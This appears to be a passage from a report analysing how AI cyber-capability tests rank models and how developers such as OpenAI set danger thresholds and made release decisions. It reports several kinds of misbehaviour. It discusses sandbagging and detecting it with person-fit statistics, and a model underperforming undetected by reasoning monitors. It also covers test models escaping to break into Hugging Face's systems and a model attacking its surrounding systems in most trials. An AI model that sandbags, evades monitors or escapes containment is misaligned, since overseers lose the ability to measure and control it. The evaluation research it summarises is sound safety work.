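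Both Astra models also treated the network as an open research problem, testing ideas and building their own tools instead of only applying known techniques. AISI hadn't seen this in its ranges before. It might be a new ability that earlier ranges didn't require because they contained a weak route. It might also result from greater general skill when there are no easy routes. Sol's failures don't distinguish between these explanations.

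Completion rates don't distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model is therefore more efficient on this range, but these figures don't show whether it could complete an attack that the older one can't.

#### The missing first stage

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a configuration error in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but their position was like that of an attacker who already has a foothold inside the network. This affects how we should interpret Zero Energy's place on an ordered scale.

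The models therefore passed the late stages of an attack without first having to break in from outside. There is no evidence of whether they could have broken in, so the cell for entry in a response matrix should be blank. On a cumulative scale, passing the late stages would imply being able to do the early ones, but filling in a pass for that reason would assume the order that the test is supposed to check.

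AISI's earlier ranges were also designed to begin after the attacker has gained access, so none of these results shows how well a model gets into a network from outside. Separate tasks provide some evidence. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that would work for anyone able to reach the server over a network. This makes it plausible that the model could sometimes break in from outside, but attacking a reachable database server is a different problem from getting past the outer defences of a well-run company.

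In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to test models separately from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If a model succeeds from inside and fails from outside, entry is the harder stage for that model. If models differ in which stage is harder, even these two stages don't form a single ordered scale.

#### No one watching the network

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice an attack and respond, so it only partly tested the models' evasion skills. This matters because GPT-6 Astra did no better than earlier OpenAI models on Irregular's evasion tasks, though it improved at almost everything else.

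A small chance of detection at each step could have a large effect on a long attack. If defenders had a 2% chance of noticing each step and stopped the attack whenever they did, about half of all 32-step attacks would fail, even for a model that never made a technical mistake. On a range with such defenders, a quieter model could beat one that was better at exploitation, so the order of the leading models might change. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators include active defenders rather than rely only on capture-the-flag tasks and undefended systems.

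The Zero Energy range also differs from a real company's network in ways that could make it easier or harder to attack. It is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. As Thesis9 points out, this gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through.

### Testing the links directly

Evaluators could find out whether linking steps is a separate ability by testing each step of a range on its own. For each one, they would set up the network as it should look just before that step and start the model there. Multiplying the success rates would give the expected rate for the whole attack if linking the steps added no difficulty. For example, a model that passes each of ten steps 93% of the time should complete the attack about 48% of the time. An actual rate of 45% would be close to that prediction, but a rate of 10% would mean that something goes wrong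 when the steps are joined.

Even a large drop in success from the separate steps to the full range would count as a second dimension only if its size differed between models. If joining the steps cut every model's success by about the same proportion, the range would be harder than its parts, but one scale could still describe the models. The case for a separate ability to link steps would be strong if GLM-5.2's success fell by a far larger proportion than Opus 4.6's on several ranges. The comparison would use the same technical content in both formats, unlike AISI's short tasks and ranges.

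Starting a model partway through an attack is also realistic. RAND observed one AI model build on progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. An attacker could likewise use one model to gain a foothold and another to move through the network, so a model that stalls early on its own could still be useful later.

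## How test conditions change the order of results

The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro and Sonnet 4.5 seemed to rank in opposite orders on short tasks and long attacks, but AISI suspects that its set-up slightly lowered DeepSeek's performance. Evaluators can check this by changing one test condition while keeping the models and tasks the same. If the order changes, it depended on more than the models' skills.

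A model may fail an easier task because it lacks a skill. It may also refuse, give up early, run out of budget, work badly with its harness, have bad luck or fail on purpose. It may pass a harder task because the answer was in its training data. A response matrix records only a pass or a fail in each case.

### Coaching on ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley noticed that some models ended their runs before using all their turns, so they reran all nine models on the 41 browser bugs with coaching, in which the test software sends the model occasional messages during a run. The table shows how many bugs six of the models reached each tier on, first without coaching and then with it. The other three models changed by at most one bug at any tier.

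| Model | Triggered the fault | Limited control | Wider control | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 → 38 | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 → 32 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 → 27 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 → 11 | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 → 21 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 → 16 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

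Without coaching, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained limited control on 16 bugs and GPT-5.5 on 13. With coaching, GPT-5.5 led by 22 to 8. Part of Gemini's drop was unrelated to skill, because about three times as many failed calls to its provider's servers cut its runs short. It reached the faulty code, the easiest step, on only 29 bugs, down from 40. GPT-5.5 would still have overtaken Gemini if Gemini had matched its uncoached score.

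Coaching also changed which results looked out of order. In the main condition, Gemini and GLM 5.1 each gained control on more bugs than another model that had triggered more faults. With coaching, both exceptions disappeared, but Gemini now gained limited control on more bugs than Kimi K2.6 or GLM 5.1 despite triggering fewer faults than either.

GPT-5.5 probably seemed weak at turning a fault into control because it gave up too early. Without coaching, it gained limited control on about half as many bugs as it triggered. With coaching, the ratio rose to 69%, close to Gemini's ratio with and without coaching. GPT-5.5 did almost as well in its vendor's tool, Codex, where it gained limited control on 20 bugs at a fifth of the cost per run. It also reached code execution once in Codex, on a bug where it had already achieved every other result in the main condition.

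Mythos Preview's fall from 18 to 16 at code execution is well within what chance could produce, and its count for wider control rose. Changing the test conditions reordered models with similar results, but Mythos Preview had a large lead at the top tier in every condition.

Lee and Brumley excluded coaching from their headline results because some models follow coaching messages and others ignore them. Scores with coaching therefore depend partly on how well a model follows instructions. Without coaching, they depend partly on how readily the model gives up, so neither condition isolates skill at building exploits.

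### Refusals and filters

Safety filters can move a model from near the top of a ranking to the bottom. In *ExploitGym* (2026), GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of 898 flaws with OpenAI's filters off, second only to Mythos Preview. With the default filters on, it exploited none, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools.

Models can still refuse tasks when a provider's filters are off, because they learned to refuse in training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks this way and GLM-5.1 refused 23. If every refusal had been a success, GPT-5.4 would have risen from 54 successes to 90 and stayed in third place, while GLM-5.1 would have risen from 4 to 27 and overtaken three models, including Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 is unlikely to have gained that much, since it rarely succeeded when it tried, but refusals still leave the order at the bottom less certain than the order at the top.

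Refusals can also reverse the expected order of results. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to analyse software flaws, demonstrate them and exploit them. Security experts rated the risk of each demonstration by how close it would bring an attacker to a working attack. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the lower-risk demonstrations and 76% of the higher-risk ones. Counting refusals as failures could therefore make the model look better at the higher-risk demonstrations.

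Provider filters, rather than the models themselves, accounted for 99.5% of these "refusals" among the seven closed models. The filters sometimes acted late, and Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases counted as refusals in which the model had already produced a working result.

Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a demonstration or an exploit, so they scored zero on the risky tasks. The three open-weight models, which rarely refused, succeeded on 59% to 64% of them. These scores help estimate what the public can do with each model, but they reveal almost nothing about which model has more skill. The success rate among accepted requests is a better measure of skill, but it is imperfect because a model may accept mainly the easier requests.

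The wording of a task can affect results as much as its content. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in defending computer systems. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" and 11.2% of similar requests without them. Two tasks that need the same skill could therefore have different pass rates because only one contains such words, and the effect would vary between models.

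### Stopping early and running out of time

Claude Opus 4.7 did worse on *ExploitGym* than the older Opus 4.6, with 7 successes against 15. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The difference is much clearer if we also count attacks that used a flaw other than the one in the task: 9 for Opus 4.7 and 36 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 often decided that a flaw was impossible to exploit and ended its run. Its average run lasted 14 minutes, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, so the reversal may reflect a difference in persistence more than a loss of skill.

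*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) found that two open-weight models made further verified progress on *ExploitBench* when their runs continued past the point where they had stopped.

Raising *ExploitGym*'s time limit from two hours to six widened Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 without changing their order. Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits in the extra time, while Opus 4.6 had made nearly all its progress in the first half hour. As with AISI's token cap, the size of a lead depends on where evaluators stop the run.

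### When the harness favours one model

A harness that helps every model equally changes the scores but not the ranking. The ranking changes when a harness suits some models better than others. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this on 22 benchmarks, none of them about cyber. They estimated how reliably a ranking would carry over to new tasks and harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1:

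Reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

M is the variation between models that persists across all tasks and harnesses. T is the variation that arises because models are suited to different tasks, H is the corresponding variation for harnesses, and E is the remaining variation. Each model attempts each of the test's t tasks in h harnesses.

Suppose M and T are both 1, H is 0.5 and E is 3.3. A test with 50 tasks and one harness has a reliability of 0.63. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because the harness would still suit some models better than others. Running 25 tasks in two harnesses takes the same 50 runs per model and gives a reliability of 0.74.

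Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in real results. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness had reliabilities from 0.94 to 0.99, but the reliabilities for rankings of the models themselves ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10.

If evaluators compare short cyber tasks with simulated networks but use a different harness for each, a model that works well only with the short-task harness will seem to lack the skills that the networks require.

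Estimates of the harness effect vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites swings of up to nearly 48 percentage points for a single model on a small coding benchmark. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of only 0 to 8 points within a model, most of them compatible with no effect, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token cap, a harness that uses many tokens could turn passes into failures even if it made little difference without the cap.

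Some apparent harness effects are partly noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 customer-service tasks and found that changing one harness setting lowered a model's score by up to four tasks. But the noise in a single trial was about two tasks, so one run per harness can't measure such an effect precisely.

### Luck and prior exposure

*ExploitGym* gave each model one attempt per task in its main comparison. Mythos Preview succeeded on 66 tasks where GPT-5.5 failed, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 29 where Mythos Preview failed, and both succeeded on 91. The paper suggests that the models use different strategies or reasoning, but two runs of the same model could overlap just as little. If a model had a 66% chance on each of 211 tasks and no chance on the rest, two runs would share about 91 successes and differ on about 95. The 66-to-29 split suggests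 that Mythos Preview is stronger overall, but only repeated runs could show that GPT-5.5 is better at some tasks.

Prior exposure can let a model pass a task that should be too hard for it. Write-ups of the *ExploitBench* bugs are public, but the grading makes random changes, so an exploit copied with its old values fails. Lee and Brumley saw models recall general techniques, much as a human expert would, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case. In one *ExploitGym* example, GPT-5.4 exploited a browser bug first reported after its training data ended, so it can't have memorised that answer.

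### Person-fit statistics

Person-fit statistics flag test-takers who fail easy items and pass hard ones. The simplest counts each person's order violations, and survey researchers commonly use it to find careless answers, according to *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*.

A more refined statistic, l_z, takes into account how surprising each result is. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives the formula:

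l_z = (l - expected l) / standard deviation of l

Here l is the logarithm of the probability of the model's exact pattern of passes and failures, given its ability and the difficulty of the tasks. A strongly negative value means the pattern is much less likely than expected from a model of that ability.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of two easy tasks, 50% for each of two medium ones and 10% for each of two hard ones. Its l_z is 0.7 if it passes both easy tasks and one medium task, and -2.7 if it passes one task at each level. Both patterns score three out of six, but the second is far less likely.

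Analysts don't know a model's true ability, so they estimate it from the same results they are checking. This makes the person-fit statistic l_z vary less than the usual cut-offs assume, so those cut-offs flag too few cases. Sinharay derives a correction for long tests, but it still assumes that the task difficulties are known and that results are locally independent, which the results of linked steps in an attack are not.

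#### Use on AI models

In August 2026, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested whether l_z could detect sandbagging, in which a model misrepresents its normal behaviour during a test, usually by underperforming. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models got this instruction for every item, and others only for one category of harm or when a certain phrase appeared. The test had 196 items about harmful requests, and the researchers set the l_z cut-off to wrongly flag 10% of 171 ordinary models.

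The statistic detected at least 80% of the selective cases under every version of the instruction. Overall, it detected 28 of the 31 runs in which the model changed its behaviour in one category and 29 of the 30 in which the model changed its behaviour on a trigger phrase. It detected only 11 of the 31 runs in which the model changed its behaviour throughout.

Uniform sandbagging can go undetected because it can look like the honest result of a weaker model. If a strong model lowers its chance of passing each task to that of a weaker one, it still passes more easy tasks than hard ones. Its estimated ability falls, and its results fit the lower estimate well. Detecting this requires earlier results from the same model. Comparing new ability estimates with old ones caught 84% of the uniform cases.

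The evidence about cyber tests is indirect. This benchmark gives higher scores for refusal, so the extra caution raised the models' scores, whereas sandbagging on a cyber test would lower them. The models were also following a simple instruction, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* acknowledges that models trained to vary their behaviour would probably be harder to detect.

#### Honest models with uneven skills

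Person fit measures how unexpected a model's results are if abilities lie on a single scale. A model that is excellent at building exploits and poor at web attacks may pass hard tasks of the first kind and fail easy tasks of the second. The statistic would flag this pattern, but it can't distinguish a second ability from deliberate failure, because both break the assumption that one number explains the results.

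Anomalous answer patterns can have other innocent explanations. Besides cheating, *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* lists guessing and taking a different approach to the questions as causes. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) found that weaker language models had more anomalous patterns than stronger ones on medical exam questions, and did not suggest that the weaker models were failing on purpose.

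False alarms would outnumber correct flags if sandbagging is rare. If 5 of 100 models sandbagged selectively and the method caught 90% of them, it would flag about 4.5 sandbagging models and 9.5 of the 95 honest ones. A flag is therefore a reason to test a model again, but it doesn't establish that the model is sandbagging.

### Repeated measurements that separate the causes

Each explanation predicts something different when evaluators repeat the test:

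| Possible cause | What to repeat or compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Many runs under identical conditions | The model passes the easier task more often overall |
| Refusal | Runs with filters on and off, with refusals counted separately | Failures coincide with refusals or blocked requests |
| Early stopping or a small budget | Longer runs, with a record of why each one ended | The model makes further progress |
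| Harness | The same tasks for all models in several harnesses | The order of models depends on the harness |
| Prior exposure | New tasks of the same kind, published after training | Success on the hard task does not carry over |
| Deliberate underperformance | Earlier results from the same model | Performance has dropped with no change in the test |
| Missing skill | Several new tasks that need the same skill | The model keeps failing in every condition |

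The last two causes are the hardest to separate. If a model has always underperformed, there is no record of its full ability to compare with, and its failures could persist in every condition, as they would if it lacked the skill. Refusal and deliberate failure can also overlap, since a model may decline a task without saying so.

Evaluators should change one condition at a time and test every model under each condition. *ExploitGym* ran most developers' models in the developers' own tools, so a difference between the results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview could come from the model, the tool or both. GPT-5.5 was the only model that Lee and Brumley ran in its developer's tool, so their results can't show whether Gemini would have gained as much from its own developer's tool.

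Repeating every test is expensive. At about $204 per run, Mythos Preview's three runs on each of the 41 bugs cost roughly $25,000 for the uncoached condition alone. Repeating only the surprising results would bias the answer, because results that looked odd by chance would tend to become ordinary on a second attempt, while results that fit the scale by chance would go unchecked. Evaluators can avoid this by also repeating a random sample of the results that looked normal.

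## What this means for danger thresholds and release decisions

AI developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone has replicated all its surprising results. To make these decisions, they use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which they must add safeguards or restrict access. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers' policies differ but share certain parts, such as an intention to measure a model's full ability and conditions for halting development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. A threshold can be sensible even if cyber skills don't form a single scale, but this depends largely on its wording and on what the developer concludes from the tests a model fails.

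### OpenAI's two levels and two routes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model can reach each of them in two ways, joined by the word "or":

| Threshold | By finding and exploiting flaws | By carrying out whole attacks |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
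| Critical | Finds unknown flaws of all severity levels and builds working exploits for them, in many well-defended critical systems, without human help | Devises and carries out new attack strategies against well-defended targets, given only a broad goal |

The rows are levels and the columns are separate routes to harm. Within a column, the wording almost guarantees the order, because a model that can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems can surely exploit more ordinary ones. OpenAI assumes no order across the columns. If a model were Critical at exploiting flaws but below High at whole attacks, OpenAI would treat it as Critical. The definitions therefore don't require a single scale of cyber skill, but an outsider can't tell from the label alone which kind of danger the model poses.

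OpenAI also tracks "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. This resembles the planning ability that might separate short tasks from full attacks. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with both long-range autonomy and High cyber skill might get past the software that contains and monitors it, and OpenAI could then lose track of all the model's other risks. A model can reach a cyber threshold by either route, but this harm requires both abilities.

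A model that reaches High needs security controls and safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment (acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

The decision starts with automated tests, each with a preset level of performance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", such as an assessment by human experts. The committee weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds a review when a model moves from research to use by staff, and another when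 it moves from there to release. The main concern changes between these stages, because skill at breaking out of a test environment matters from the first experiment, while help to criminals matters mostly once outsiders have access.

### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber skill in Astra, a model still in development. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

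OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on *ExploitBench*, so that benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, so it assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra executed code on these much more often than Sol did, using far fewer tokens, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and built working attacks from them.

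All of this evidence concerns the exploit route. AISI's Zero Energy results are more relevant to the whole-attack route, although nobody was defending that network. Because either route was enough to meet the threshold, OpenAI didn't have to show that Astra was dangerous at every stage of an attack. A rule that also required skill at evasion would have made the decision harder, since evasion was Astra's weak point in Irregular's tests.

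The threshold requires success in "many" critical systems, but OpenAI's public account describes only one browser and one operating system in any detail. Generalizing from two systems to many assumes that the skill carries over to other targets. Astra's results on Irregular's real-product challenges partly support this assumption, but Astra solved none of the challenges that Irregular rated Elite. A model can evidently be at the top of OpenAI's scale without reaching the top of Irregular's.

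OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached the Critical threshold. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards used inside the company: encrypted copies of the model, alignment tests it had to pass before staff could use it, and an initial period of restricted use. The threshold determined which safeguards were needed, and the release decision depended on whether OpenAI judged them good enough.

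Other developers' policies differ. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one cyber level, which a model reaches if its help with high-impact attacks would add enough to the expected severe harm. That level is based on help to attackers, whereas OpenAI's is based mostly on automation. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal cyber threshold, but a company can restrict a model without one, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release.

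### Three rules applied to the same models

Suppose evaluators score two skills from 0 to 1, exploiting flaws and moving through a network. Three models have the same average but different profiles:

| Model | Exploits | Networks | Average above 0.6? | Either above 0.8? | Both above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | no | yes | no |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.9 | no | yes | no |
| R | 0.55 | 0.55 | no | no | yes |

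The average rule catches none of them. Lowering its cut-off to 0.5 would catch all three, but no cut-off could separate them.

If the two skills formed a single scale, a model with more exploit skill would always have more network skill too. The choice of rule would then hardly matter, because a suitable cut-off on exploit skill alone could replace any of the three. The rules conflict only because models like P and Q might exist.

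The best rule depends on who would carry out the attack. Suppose an attack has two independent parts, and each score is the model's chance of completing one of them. The table shows the chance that the whole attack succeeds if the model works alone, or if a human takes over one part and completes it 90% of the time.

| Model | Works alone | Human does the network part | Human does the exploit part |
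|---|---|---|---|
| P | 18% | 81% | 18% |
| Q | 18% | 18% | 81% |
| R | 30% | 50% | 50% |

R is the most dangerous model if it works alone, so a rule that requires both skills suits unattended attacks. P is much more dangerous when its user is a criminal group that can navigate company networks but can't write exploits. A rule triggered by either skill suits that case, and any other in which attackers can supply or buy the skill the model lacks.

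The average suits harm that adds up. Suppose a skilled group needs 100 hours for each part, and each score is the share of those hours that the model saves. All three models then save the group 110 of its 200 hours, so the average is right to treat them as equal. A developer would still have to decide how many saved hours are too many.

Rules applied to one model at a time can also miss attackers who combine models. An attacker who used P for the exploit and Q for the network would succeed 81% of the time, yet neither model would trigger the rule that requires both skills.

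A model can meet one of OpenAI's thresholds by any one route. The whole-attack route comes closer to requiring a combination of skills, since a model that can't manage one necessary stage can't carry out the attack alone.

The rules also differ in how reliably they work with small tests. If evaluators give each model 20 tasks per skill, R's measured scores will both exceed 0.5 only about 35% of the time, because its true scores are close to the cut-off. P will score above 0.8 on exploits about 87% of the time. Lowering the "both" cut-off to 0.4 would flag R 76% of the time, but would also flag a model with true scores of 0.45 on both skills about a third of the time.

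### Ruling out a hard task because of an easier one

Tests of the most dangerous skills can take days of expert time, so it is tempting to try an easier task first and stop if the model fails it. The reasoning is that a model which fails the easier task can't do the harder one. In the ten-model example used earlier to explain the tests for a scale, task C was the hardest and two models passed it. If C stands for the dangerous skill, screening has these results:

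| Screening task | Models that go on to task C | Models able to do C that it finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 of 2 |
| A (easy) | 8 | 2 of 2 |
| B (medium) | 5 | 1 of 2 |

Screening on B halves the testing but misses half the dangerous models. Because results on B and C are unrelated among these ten models, picking five at random would on average have found just as many. Screening on A is safe here but saves only two tests.

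The inference is sound if the harder task can't be done without the easier one. A model that can't run commands on a computer can't break into another computer by itself. But supposed prerequisites aren't always necessary, as the skipped steps on *ExploitBench* showed.

If the easier task is not a strict prerequisite for the harder one, failing it is only evidence that a model can't do the harder one. The strength of that evidence depends on how often models that can do the harder task fail the easier one. Suppose evaluators start with a 10% chance that a model can do the harder task, and that half of the models that can't do it pass the easier one. If 95% of the models that can do the harder task pass the easier one, a failure lowers the chance to about 1%. If only 70% pass, a failure lowers it to about 6%. To know which pass rate applies, evaluators need results from many models that can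 do the harder task. For the most dangerous tasks, there may be one such model, or none.

The inference also requires that the failure reflects a missing skill and not a refusal or the test conditions.

OpenAI's automated tests can act as a screen of this kind. If a model stays below the preset levels, the Preparedness Framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to conclude that it hasn't reached High or Critical and to recommend no further action. Whether this misses dangerous models depends on how closely the tests match the skills in the thresholds. Tests made up of exploits and puzzles would be a weak screen for whole attacks on company networks. The group can also ask for a deep dive if it wants more evidence, so how strict the screen is depends on the group.

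The framework uses a similar shortcut for models derived from others. If a model didn't reach High, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from it ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their abilities have increased significantly. That seems reasonable for a smaller copy that is weaker at everything. But further training on one kind of task could raise a single dangerous skill while leaving the model's general results almost unchanged.

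With little extra testing, developers can catch some of the screen's mistakes by giving the hard, dangerous task to a random sample of the models that failed the screen. Testing two of the five models that failed B would find the one that can do the hard task 40% of the time, and repeating this over several rounds would show how often the screen misses such a model. A model that reliably passes the hard task is dangerous however it does on the easier ones, so its results there don't need a similar check.

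### Trigger tests that models stop passing

Developers often want a warning before a model reaches a threshold, so that they have time to build safeguards. A trigger test provides this if success on it rises before the dangerous skill does. But if the response is non-monotonic, so that success on the trigger task falls again as models improve, the warning can switch itself off. Here is an invented case with five generations of a model:

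| Generation | Passes the trigger task | Passes the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 65% | 5% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 60% | 45% |
| 5 | 45% | 75% |

A trigger set at 70% goes off only for the third generation. If the developer never formally tested that generation, perhaps because it was a research model, the trigger would never go off. Widening the safety margin by lowering the trigger to 50% gives a warning one generation earlier, but the fifth and most dangerous model still falls below it.

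Forecasts fail in the same way. Someone extrapolating from the first three generations would expect the fourth to pass the trigger task almost every time. After seeing the fifth, they might conclude that the danger was receding, even though the model had just passed the dangerous task three times out of four.

A partial remedy is for the developer to assume, once one generation has set off the trigger, that all later ones would too, until a direct test of the dangerous skill shows otherwise. That would work in this example as long as someone tested the third generation.

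Nobody has firmly established that any cyber skill declines as models improve, but measured scores could easily decline. In OpenAI's tests of whether models could be talked into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If both models refused that often on a test of skill, and evaluators counted refusals as failures, Astra would look weaker despite being the stronger model, because it couldn't score above 8.5% while Sol could reach 41%. OpenAI's framework avoids this by calling for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses.

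Deliberate underperformance is harder to remove. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could underperform on tests without the monitors of its written reasoning detecting it. OpenAI bases this mainly on tests in which it instructed the model to evade the monitors, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. For models that might deliberately underperform, the framework recommends either testing methods that overcome the problem or a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. Results on other tasks are a good basis for that estimate only if the skills tend to rise together.

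A forecast based on an average can also go wrong when one skill stays flat. The average of Irregular's three short-task skills rose from 69% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 84% for GPT-6 Astra, and a straight line through those points would soon pass 90%. But Astra already scores 100% on two of the skills, so any further rise has to come from the third, evasion, which has barely changed. Forecasting each skill separately would show this.

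Even when every score rises, it is very uncertain when a model will reach a threshold. AISI has published two doubling times, eight months and 4.7 months. If the threshold lies at a time horizon 16 times longer than today's, a model would reach it in 32 months at the first rate and 19 at the second. Warnings have sometimes been short, and a margin that looks large in test points may amount to a few weeks. OpenAI cautioned in December 2025 that its upcoming models were likely to pose a high risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), and released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. Six months later it could no longer rule out Critical, and 25 days after that it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

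### One score or several triggers

A single score has advantages for anyone writing a rule. Legislators and journalists can understand it, and it allows a direct comparison of two developers' models. It also leaves less room for selective reporting, because a company with ten separate scores can draw attention to the two that look reassuring. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, looked much closer to American models on the tests its developer chose than on the pool CAISI had fixed in advance.

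The last argument is weaker than it looks. CAISI's result shows the value of committing to the tests beforehand, but an evaluator can do that just as easily with a list of separate skills. Comparability is a stronger argument, as long as the models being compared have similar strengths.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires extra monitoring of training and tests that involve tools for all models "of Sol capability or higher". A single ranking could mislead here, because a model that was weaker than Sol overall but better at escaping from test environments might fall outside the rule, depending on how OpenAI measures "capability".

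The other is a clause in the framework about rival developers. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The argument for this is that the danger already exists. But a rival's model that was Critical only at exploiting flaws would add little to the danger from unattended attacks on whole networks. Comparing only the models' labels could justify relaxing safeguards against both dangers, when their skill profiles would justify relaxing at most one.

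Having several triggers also lets a developer match the safeguards to the skill. A model that writes excellent exploits needs tight control over who can request them, while one that can keep an attack going for hours without supervision needs close monitoring of long runs. OpenAI partly does this by offering separate access for advanced cyber work, since most Astra users don't need a browser exploit.

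Having several triggers leads to more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of setting off each of five independent triggers, it will set off at least one about 23% of the time. Retesting with fresh tasks, and acting only if the same trigger goes off twice, would reduce this to about 1%. But a dangerous model with a 90% chance of setting off its trigger on each test would then go undetected 19% of the time instead of 10%. A developer can avoid this tradeoff by adding temporary safeguards after the first alarm and waiting for the second test before making them permanent. OpenAI did something similar with Astra in August, when it tightened security because it couldn't rule out Critical and then continued testing.

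Even temporary safeguards have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also warned users that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Defenders are also worse off when they can't use the best model to find flaws in their own systems.

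Missing a danger can do more harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do, as its chief scientist acknowledged. The company had reserved its monitoring for the work it considered most dangerous.

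More skill also doesn't always mean more danger from the model's own behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the same evaluation to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests. Astra, the more skilled of the two, never did, so ranking the models by this kind of misbehaviour would reverse their order by cyber skill. OpenAI has since cautioned in its system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

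Safety cases could accommodate profiles more easily than a single threshold can. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and industries such as aviation rely on them. It can give a different reason why each route to harm is acceptably safe, for example that the model can't write the exploit, or that it could but monitoring would stop the attack. If the reason is inability, the case should rest on a direct test of that skill, for the same reasons that screening on task B was unsafe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it treats full safety cases as a long-term aim.

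### Thresholds based on harm

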